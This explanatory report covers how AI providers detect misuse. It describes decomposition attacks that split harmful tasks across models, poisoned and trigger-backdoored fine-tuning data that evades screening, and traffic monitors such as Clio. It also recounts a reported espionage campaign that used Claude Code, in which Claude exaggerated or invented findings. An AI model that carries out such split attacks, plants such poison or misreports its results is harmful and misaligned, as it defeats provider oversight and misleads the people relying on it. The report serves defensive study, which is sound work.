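Randomised response is one defence that meets the limit. It returns the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. To keep the expected leakage of each answer below ε, the provider sets t to ε divided by the largest leakage that any single unprotected answer could cause.

In the example, a direct answer would leak 3 bits, so t is 0.1 ÷ 3, or one in thirty. Honest users subject to the defence would get a real answer to only one in thirty requests on average, which would make the service almost useless to them. An attacker who asked the harmful question directly 30 times would still have about a 64% chance (1 − (29/30)³⁰) of getting the answer at least once. The expected leakage would then be about 1.9 bits, within the 3 bits that the theorem permits.

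A cleverer defence might do better, but Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit for every defence that caps each answer at ε. Let U be the information that an honest user expects to gain about their own question from one answer. Then

U ≤ ε + min(N + R).

N is the uncertainty about the honest user's question that would remain for someone who already knew the answer to the harmful one. R is the information that the same answer gives an attacker about permissible conclusions (those outside A_q). The minimum is over all harmful questions and all starting beliefs in Φ, so a single harmful question that overlaps heavily with the honest one makes the limit strict.

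The proof splits the information an answer can give the honest user into two parts. The part that also bears on the harmful question is at most ε bits of dangerous information plus R bits of permissible information. The part that concerns only the honest user's question is at most N bits. If the honest user needs exactly the fact that the attacker needs, N is zero, and if R is also zero, the user can expect to learn at most ε bits, or 0.1 bit in the example. If the honest question has 5 bits of uncertainty and is unrelated to any harmful question, the theorem allows 5.1 bits, so it imposes no real restriction.

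The loss of usefulness therefore falls mainly on matched benign requests. Sun and colleagues later examined this conflict between safety and usefulness for services that cannot link their users. The size of the loss in practice depends on how strong a guarantee the provider wants. The theorem covers defences that must hold against every belief in Φ. A company willing to accept some successful attacks could preserve more usefulness, but it would have to measure the trade-off itself because the proof does not quantify it.

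### Safe models in combination

The mosaic argument concerns a user who gets every piece from one model, so every piece has to be acceptable. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, considered attackers who use two models. One is highly capable but refuses harmful requests, and the other rarely refuses but cannot do difficult work. Both may look safe when tested separately, because neither completes a harmful task. But many harmful tasks combine difficult, innocent work, which the capable model will do, with easy, harmful work, which the weaker model can do.

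In a test of writing code with deliberate security flaws, a weak model and a capable one succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Splitting the task and giving every part to the same model did not produce this gain, which suggests that combining the models mattered more than splitting the task. The benefit was smaller for another weak model, which succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with the same capable partner. Success generally rose as either model in the pair improved. The researchers used one AI model to create the tasks and another to judge the results, so the exact rates are less reliable than the large differences.

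Testing a model by itself can therefore underestimate how much it helps an attacker. Jones and colleagues recommend testing each model alongside others that attackers could use, and continuing to test it after release. The release of a new weak model can make an older, capable one more dangerous. If the attacker runs the weak model privately, the capable model's provider receives only the harmless parts of the task, even if it links user accounts on its own service.

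### Whether the attacker could have managed anyway

One objection is that the harmless parts are available elsewhere, in textbooks, through search engines or from other models. If an attacker could easily get the same help without the guarded model, refusing it would prevent little harm and still inconvenience honest users. The alphabet example shows that this objection is sometimes right.

The 2024 experiments answer this question only partly. Glukhov and colleagues compare the attacking model's beliefs before and after it queries the larger model, and Jones and colleagues compare each pair of models with either model working alone. These comparisons show that the capable model added to what the weak one could do alone, but not what the attacker could have achieved with a search engine or a different capable model.

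To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure uplift, which is how much more of a harmful task someone completes with a capable, guarded model than without it. The comparison group needs every other resource that a real attacker would have. Suppose attackers complete 10% of a task with a weak model, 40% when they also use public sources, and 45% when they add the guarded model. The uplift is 5 percentage points, whereas comparing with the weak model alone would give 35. Researchers would also need to record the time and money attackers spend, because finding scattered parts and fitting them together may be most of the work. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 began to measure uplift for decomposition directly.

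Measured uplift also depends on which models are removed. If two companies offer equally helpful models, removing only one changes nothing, so each company could truthfully report an uplift of zero. Removing both might stop the attack. The uplift from one model measures what its company can prevent by acting alone, and the uplift from all comparable models together measures what the companies could prevent by acting jointly.

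## Training data: from screening samples to examining the whole set

Customers of a fine-tuning service upload example conversations, and the model learns to answer as the assistant does in them. Most customers want something ordinary, such as a model that writes in their company's style, but an attacker can use the same service to remove a model's refusals. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites an experiment in which ten samples were enough to make a model answer arbitrary harmful questions.

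Providers screen uploads largely sample by sample. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) quotes an OpenAI rule under which the company rejects a dataset if too many samples violate its usage policies, or if the dataset is intended to produce outputs that violate them. The rule counts violations across the whole set, but Davies and colleagues still class it as pointwise screening because it checks each sample alone. A dataset of any size therefore has zero violations if each of its samples passes.

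Egler and colleagues ran eight attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels harmful text. It flagged nothing in most of them. One dataset hid 10 adversarial samples among 990 from a public collection. The tool flags about 11% of that collection, including a passage that reflects on death, but it flagged none of the 10 adversarial samples.

Davies and colleagues showed that a set of natural, individually benign samples can teach a model forbidden behaviour that pointwise filters miss. They expected judging samples together to be difficult too, because training sets can be very large and an attacker can vary the samples so that a random subset contains too few related ones to look suspicious. Mixing in irrelevant data would dilute the pattern further, as in the calculation for suspicion scores. In a small experiment, a model learned the forbidden behaviour nearly as well when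 the samples were much more varied. The researchers did not test a detector that reads many samples at once, so the difficulty of detection remains an inference.

A defender who knows the attack has a much easier task. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt two of these datasets with harmless questions and gave a language model a description of the attack and the key to it, neither of which a real provider would have. In each dataset, the model removed all 1,035 poisoned samples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones.

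Fine-tuning is easier to monitor than request traffic in one respect, because the samples combine on the provider's servers. The provider has the complete dataset before training and the finished model afterwards, and can examine both before anyone uses the model. In a decomposition attack, the attacker combines the answers on their own computer, where the provider cannot see the result.

### Spectral signatures

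Researchers first developed methods for examining whole training sets to protect image classifiers from backdoors. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds training images that carry a small mark and a false label. The trained classifier then works normally except on images with that mark. For example, a sticky note on a stop sign could make the classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign.

The method of Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, starts by training a classifier on the suspect data. For each label, it then collects the classifier's internal representations of the images, which are lists of numbers from one of its later layers. Call the representation of image i R(xᵢ) and the average for that label R̄. The method subtracts R̄ from every representation and finds v, the direction in which the results vary most. Each image gets the outlier score

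τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new classifier on the rest.

This works because the mark is a reliable clue to the false label, so training amplifies it inside the classifier. When Tran and colleagues tried the method on the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

They also proved that the method can reliably separate clean from poisoned images if the squared distance between the averages of their representations is at least 6σ²/ε. Here, ε is the poisoned share of the images with a given label, and σ² is the largest variance of either group's representations in any direction. If 10% of the images are poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart to meet this condition. At 1%, they must be about 24.5σ apart. The method may still work when the condition isn't met, but the condition shows why rare poison is harder to find.

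The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one test, 250 poisoned images carried a mark and the label "horse", and the trained classifier labeled 99.8% of marked test images as horses. The method removed all 250 poisoned images. After retraining, that rate fell to 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for a classifier trained without any poisoned images. In the worst published run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but the retrained classifier no longer responded to the mark.

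The defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that number from each label. With a limit of 250 and ten labels, it discards 3,750 images to catch at most 250 poisoned ones. It would discard just as many from a clean dataset, because it ranks images by how suspicious they are without testing whether any are poisoned.

### Activation clustering

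Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also looked inside a classifier trained on the suspect data, but sorted the samples into groups. They reasoned that the classifier gives a poisoned stop sign and a genuine speed limit sign the same label for different reasons, and that its activations (the values its artificial neurons produce) should reflect the difference. The method takes the activations of the last hidden layer for all the samples with one label, compresses them to ten numbers per sample and divides the samples into two clusters.

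When 10% of the data was poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean images of handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It also found every poisoned sample among traffic signs, and among film reviews in which the backdoor trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text.

The clustering step always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether either one is poisoned. A small cluster is one clue, since clean data usually splits more evenly. But one clean set of digits split 30/70, while a set of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71. Chen and colleagues got better results from a slower check, in which they removed a suspicious cluster, trained a new classifier without it and used that classifier to label the removed samples. It gave 99% of the removed warning signs their correct labels,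 which showed that the attacker's labels were false.

### How the older methods have fared

Both methods need poisoned samples to form a distinct minority in the trained model's internal representations. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that samples poisoned with subtle backdoors do not always separate well from clean ones. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) showed that both methods can miss most of the poisoned samples when an attacker designs the attack to evade detection.

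The 2018 methods are also harder to apply to text, because they compare samples that share a label, and a dataset of questions and free-form answers has no short list of labels. Text can also be poisoned without a trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, studied an attack that replaces secure code in training samples with insecure code that does the same job, and leaves the accompanying descriptions unchanged. Neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could isolate the poisoned samples in the three models tested. A conventional scanner that searches code for known security flaws also missed some poisoned samples and flagged clean code.

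Researchers continue to adapt spectral signatures to code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports backdoors that worked every time with only 1% of the data poisoned. At that rate, the original guarantee holds only if poisoned and clean samples are very widely separated.

Draganov and colleagues tried both methods and two related ones on language-model data meant to give a model a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. Models trained on the filtered data still named the target as their favourite in 30% to 82% of answers. Two conditions made this a hard test. Every sample in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The researchers also took their representations from a separate, general-purpose embedding model, which had not trained on the poison and so had not amplified it. The first condition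 is realistic for a fine-tuning service, though, because a customer who supplies the whole dataset can poison all of it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a more basic difficulty. They found that a model can acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design and repeats it with variations. A "teacher" model is instructed to love a particular animal and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. The researchers then ask the student what its favourite animal is.

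Nief and colleagues trained each student model on 10,000 filtered samples and collected 100 answers to each of 50 questions. Before training, their model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%.

The effect was fragile. The students trained with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. The trait usually passed best at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. A preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service,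 but OpenAI does not publish the details of its training method, so it is unclear how far these limits apply there.

The opening line given to the student also mattered. Nief and colleagues trained one student with an opening line that called it ChatGPT. When the test began with the same line, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. The figure fell to 13.0% with no opening line and 0.9% with one that called the student Qwen. Someone who tested this student with the wrong opening line would conclude that the training had no effect.

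A content filter that checks for meaning will find nothing about wolves in this data, whether it checks one list or all 10,000, because the lists contain only numbers. Examining the lists together helps only if the monitor compares something other than meaning, such as how often each digit appears, with lists from a teacher without the trait. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment that removed the effect by skipping, during training, the places where the teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. This requires the teacher's predictions, and a provider that receives a customer's file normally has no access to the teacher.

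The original form of subliminal learning is a limited threat to fine-tuning services, partly because it hardly works between different models. Draganov and colleagues extended it to ordinary-looking questions and short answers, and their version worked between different models. Their main filters, including a language model that had been told the target and the method, flagged at most 6% of the poisoned samples, roughly the same rate as for clean data.

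They also had another model rewrite every answer, with mixed results. In GPT-4.1 Mini, the share of answers that named Ronald Reagan as a favourite was 24%, compared with 78% in a control, but the share that named the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the samples but did not formally test whether human reviewers would.

### Comparing and describing datasets

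A defender can also compare a suspect dataset with one that is known to be ordinary. The simplest version counts words. Draganov and colleagues flagged samples containing words that were far more common in the suspect data than in a reference set. This caught every sample with a nonsense trigger word and raised no false alarms. On a dataset about food, it caught none of the poisoned samples, while a language model given a description of the attack caught them all. On the hidden-preference data, the word count mostly picked up irrelevant features such as code formatting.

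Counting words can show that two datasets differ, but not whether the difference matters. A language model can describe the difference so that a person or another program can check it. In one of Draganov and colleagues' filters, a model read 1,000 samples, listed suspicious themes and then removed the samples that matched them. When it wasn't given a description of the attack, the filter found at most about 1% of the poisoned samples. The model looked for signs of bad behaviour, but the poison was a mild preference with every explicit reference removed.

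General-purpose detectors of unusual text had similar trouble in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which tested three on the questions, the answers and both together. Most of these tests found no poisoned samples. The best result was an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect detector scores 1. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. The poisoned samples looked like ordinary material on the right subject, so detectors looking for unusual text mostly missed them.

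### An auditor that reads the data and questions the model

Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent, a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job much as a human inspector might. The agent (Claude Sonnet 4 in the main tests) has access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and ends each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10. It chooses freely among six tools:

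- viewing individual training samples
- obtaining a summary of the whole dataset
- putting the same question to both models
- running a benchmark of 330 harmful requests
- running that benchmark in a form tailored to the suspected attack
- writing and running computer code

The summary tool reads the data in blocks of 100 samples. One model picks out suspicious samples in each block, and another condenses the findings. This helped the agent find the ten adversarial samples among 990 ordinary ones. The tool is less suited to finding a pattern spread thinly across the dataset, because no model reads more than 100 samples at once. A relation between samples in distant blocks can be detected only if the notes on each block happen to include the relevant details.

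The tailored benchmark matters because many fine-tuned models misbehave only under particular conditions. Some of the attack datasets taught a model to communicate in code. The agent worked out the code from a few training samples, translated a harmful request into it and sent it to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful answer. The ordinary benchmark would have missed this because its requests are in plain English.

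The researchers audited each of eight malicious and five benign fine-tuned models 20 times. The table shows recall at different limits on the false-positive rate, with the AUC in the last column.

| Tools available to the agent | No false positives | 1% | 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training samples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
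| Samples and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Samples, questions and dataset summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Samples, questions and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All of these except the standard benchmark, plus computer code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The main result is a recall of 56.2% at a 1% false-positive rate. The false-positive rate comes from 100 audits of five benign models, so 1% means one false alarm. If no false alarms are allowed, recall with the same tools falls to 6.2%. The audits are not independent, because they repeat the same five models, but even if they were, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Combining samples, questions and the tailored benchmark looks safer, since it catches 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms and has the highest AUC.

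The base rate matters here too. Suppose one fine-tuning job in 1,000 is malicious and a provider audits 100,000 jobs. At the headline rates, the provider would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and wrongly flag 999 others, so about one flag in nineteen would be correct.

Many false alarms had understandable causes. Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and a persistent auditor can sometimes get a harmful answer from an unaltered model. The agent gave high scores to a model trained on Kashmiri text, which occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, and to one trained on protein data, which the agent mistook for false medical information. The Kashmiri case is only partly an error, because a provider may want to withhold a model that answers harmful requests even if the customer meant no harm. An honest customer would then lose the use of the model.

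The agent did worst on a model that had acquired bad behaviour through subliminal learning. When it did flag that model, it often did so because it mistook the repeated instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get round the model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues also warn that an attacker could add samples meant to mislead the agent, although their attempts to distract it failed.

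When a second agent reviewed ten separate audits and investigated further, recall with only samples and questions rose from 5.6% to 49.4%, with no false alarms. A single audit with those tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a review would probably still cost much less than the training.

### Examining the data or testing the model

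By examining the data, a provider can reject a bad dataset before paying to train on it. The provider can also find triggers that testing would miss. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, that phrase may have to appear in the training data, but a tester who doesn't know the phrase could ask thousands of questions without using it.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) gives some of the best evidence for working from the data. Its method estimates how strongly each sample influenced the trained model, so it can be used only after a model has been trained on the data. It then checks the most influential samples for signs of the unwanted behaviour. In tests on text-summarisation models with 5,000 to 30,000 training samples, the poisoned samples were concentrated near the top of the influence ranking.

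The second step is essential. If 10% of 10,000 samples are poisoned and the defender examines the most influential 20%, at least half of those 2,000 candidates are clean. The tests used datasets with 5% to 20% of samples poisoned, far more than the ten in a thousand (1%) that Egler and colleagues hid.

Testing the model measures the harm directly, even when the data looks innocent. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) needs no access to the training data. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on a range of tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, and compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next word. The tasks with the largest differences are the most likely targets, and a second stage checks those tasks for biased content. In tests that included 216 poisoned models, the method raised few false alarms on clean ones. It was also better at detecting attacks that had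 worked well, so many of the attacks it missed had probably had little effect.

That method is for attacks that bias a whole task without a trigger. A model that behaves normally until it receives a secret phrase is much harder to test. Draganov and colleagues asked models with a hidden preference direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and a language-model judge flagged something odd in 100% of the evaluations. The judge also flagged 30% of the evaluations of a clean model, far too many false alarms for routine use. When the preference appeared only after a trigger, direct questioning did substantially worse. Petri, an automated auditing program, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one, with or without a trigger.

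The audits by Egler and colleagues suggest that the two approaches work best together, because a tester can use the data to decide what to try. At a 1% false-positive rate, reading samples alone caught 23.1% of attacks, questioning the models alone caught 1.4%, and combining both with the tailored benchmark caught 47.7%. Without that benchmark, combining the two did slightly worse than reading samples alone.

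This partnership fails when the data contains no readable clue, as in subliminal learning. Draganov and colleagues suggest comparing a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning, which could reveal a change without anyone guessing the question that triggers it. They also recommend checking where training data came from, but a fine-tuning provider usually has to rely on what the customer says.

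## 2024 to 2026: AI companies search their traffic for patterns after the fact

Chat traffic is harder to inspect than a fine-tuning dataset, which a customer submits all at once. It arrives as millions of messages a day, far more than people could read, and nothing marks which conversations belong together. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses language models to group this traffic without deciding beforehand what to look for.

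### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio samples conversations and extracts attributes of each one, which its designers call facets. Ordinary software computes the simple facets, such as the number of turns. A language model supplies the rest, including a short summary of what the user wanted, and has instructions to leave out anything private.

Next, Clio turns each summary into an embedding and groups the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The operator chooses k, which can be many thousands. Because Clio clusters the summaries and not the raw text, the question that the summarising model answers determines which conversations are grouped together. Asking about the topic groups people who want help with the same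 subject, while asking about the user's prompting style might group accounts that run the same script on different subjects.

Another model then reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still reveals private details. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones. The designers estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

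To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of them under the correct one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the model's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably also lowered the quality of the test conversations. Staff who checked real conversations by hand judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

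These figures show that Clio sorts conversations well by topic, but they do not measure its recall for coordinated abuse, since nobody knew how much abuse the real traffic contained. In long conversations about several topics, the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests and typically focused on the more harmful ones. This error is worse for detecting combined harm than the averages suggest, because the parts of a decomposed task do not look harmful and so are the most likely to be left out.

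To test privacy, the researchers had a model score material from 5,000 real conversations on a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries, and no cluster description scored below 4. The scoring model was right on about 98% of 1,237 test examples. The researchers relied on empirical tests because formal guarantees such as differential privacy are hard to apply to free text. Their tests used ordinary conversations, whereas *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines deliberate attempts to extract private information from Clio's output.

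### The abuse that Clio found

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the final privacy check and the minimum cluster size, which would otherwise discard a ring of three or four accounts. A small number of authorised staff can then trace a cluster back to the accounts in it. The privacy results for cluster descriptions therefore do not apply to safety work.

In one of these runs, Clio grouped many conversations in which different accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. The violation lay entirely in the coordination between accounts, since no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

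Two other cases are less clear. In the first, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to engage Claude in sexual role-play, which Anthropic prohibits even in a single conversation. Screening each conversation separately could have flagged that content, but Anthropic generally does not ban an account for one such violation. It removed these accounts because they acted together. In the second case, Clio drew attention to heavy traffic from several accounts that turned out to be reselling access to Claude. A search for matching text would have missed several of these operations because of the formats they used, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

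Clio can also expose mistakes in pointwise screening. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's existing classifiers flagged it. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. However, the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and job applications, possibly because these documents contain a lot of personal information. The operators in OpenAI's employment case made the same requests, but these classifiers were flagging honest applicants without even screening for fraud. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

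The keyword spam was easy to find because there was so much of it. If Clio samples one conversation in every hundred and an attacker spreads a task over ten conversations, the sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them and only about a 0.4% chance of including two or more. Even if Clio processed every conversation, k-means would probably put parts with different content in different clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare patterns and cannot prove that a kind of abuse is absent. They treat its clusters as leads for human investigators, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

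### Summaries of summaries

Clio surveys many users at once but keeps only a sentence or two about each conversation. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and its staff wanted to see in more detail how individual customers used it. A single request to click a button on a website could come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitor Anthropic built for this problem.

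In the first stage, a model reads one interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long (the small units in which a model processes text and images). It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens that covers the user's intent and any real-world effects. In the second stage, a model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. At 300 tokens each, 500 summaries total 150,000 tokens, no more than a single long interaction. The report divides the user's activity into types, assigns a level of potential harm and cites representative interactions, so that a human reviewer can check the conclusion against the originals.

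A conventional classifier reduces each interaction to a number. If a thousand clicks each score close to zero, their average is also close to zero and does not show what the user clicked on. The summaries keep that information, so the second model can recognise that one user has spent all day clicking advertisements. The method can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. The monitor flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, although the instructions did not specifically mention this.

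The weakness is the first stage, which is still pointwise. If the first model leaves out a detail that matters only in combination, that detail is lost, as with the auditing agent's summaries of training data. A user with several accounts would also normally appear in separate reports.

Sumers and colleagues had raters compare the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. The raters found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. For the second stage, the researchers measured precision and recall against reviewers' judgments but did not publish the figures, though they say the reports were highly reliable indicators of usage patterns. That claim is hard to assess because reviewers read each report first and examined the underlying prompts only if they agreed that it indicated a possible violation. This procedure is much better at detecting false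 alarms than violations the reports missed.

Apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful activity the monitor found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse in the first months, or the monitor may have missed it.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

A much more serious case followed within a year. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

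The attackers' software split each operation into technical tasks, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms running defensive tests. Their software kept track of the attack and combined the results across sessions, so Claude could do the work without seeing its broader purpose. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a system to breaking into it.

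Anthropic explains how the attackers joined the sessions together but says very little about how its own staff or software did so. It says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. A monitor could have recognised a pattern over many requests, but a pointwise screen, which checks each request separately, also has more chances to flag something during a long attack. If each request had a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others, 5,000 requests would set off at least one with a probability of more than 99%. The case shows that Anthropic eventually noticed a decomposed attack, but it is weak evidence that aggregate monitoring was responsible.

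Speed may have been another clue. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its shorter public announcement and corrected the error the next day. A high rate justifies only a closer look, since honest companies also run automated agents.

Before Anthropic noticed the attackers, Claude had already collected passwords in the successful intrusions, moved through internal networks and extracted private data, which it sorted by intelligence value. In one case it copied account details from a database and created a hidden account to preserve access. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. Banning the attackers' accounts could not undo this. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts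 as it identified them, so some may have kept working for several days after the first detection. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the attackers went unnoticed.

Outsiders have little evidence to check this account against. Anthropic did not publish the network addresses, malicious files or other technical traces that security teams normally use to look for the same attackers in their own systems. It also did not explain how it attributed the attacks to China or calculated the 80% to 90% figure, beyond referring to the speed, volume and pattern of requests. The company has a commercial interest in the story, since the report recommends using AI for cyber defence. But the report also includes some unflattering details. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.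 Anthropic also admitted that it was still prototyping early detection for autonomous attacks.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, partly because publicly available software reproduces much of it. Its newer report does include technical traces for some cases. One of these cases shows that linking requests by account can fail when access is stolen. Criminals stole an AI access key, a code that lets software use a model on its owner's behalf, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A monitor that grouped requests by key would have attributed the attackers' requests to the key's owner.

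### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 left much more evidence in its traffic, because the accused laboratories needed many answers to train their own models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A sudden shift like this across many accounts is a useful sign that they serve the same customer.

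The laboratories reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Investigators therefore had to find the pool and also work out who was behind which requests. For Moonshot, they matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and for MiniMax, they compared the timing of requests with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services.

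The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls the company's report of 10 September its most detailed account of Claude misuse. It adds campaigns by further Chinese companies, including the retailer and cloud provider Alibaba, the AI company Zhipu and the electronics maker Xiaomi. Anthropic gives these figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
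|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no total given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

Volume alone would expose some of these accounts but not others. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Xiaomi's traffic comes to about 13 exchanges per account per day, well within the range of an ordinary programmer. The real traffic was probably uneven, but these averages show why a per-account usage limit would not have stopped both campaigns.

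The content of requests can be just as unhelpful for detecting a copying campaign. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers as training data. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days. These looked like genuine requests because they came from real people who thought they were using another model. They were part of a copying campaign only because of how they reached Claude and what happened to the answers.

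For this reason, Anthropic relies heavily on signals from outside the text. It looks for metadata and irregular activity that connect accounts to a proxy network, then tries to attribute the network to an organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. It can also require suspicious accounts to verify their identity. Classifiers trained to detect extraction also provide evidence from the content, such as a fixed instruction that makes Claude write out its reasoning. Even so, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so two requests from one account were not necessarily for the same company.

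None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported on the claims. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a normal training method, but objects that these companies did it covertly, without permission and through fraudulent accounts. Fortune's coverage (2026) touched on where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, because the accused are its competitors and its February announcement used the campaigns to argue for restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China.

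According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic notes that Google has also published a tracker of such attacks. These disclosures make it more likely that the copying Anthropic reported took place, but they do not confirm its counts or its attribution of particular accounts. OpenAI also cites patterns of behaviour and outside tips as evidence of links in its threat reports.

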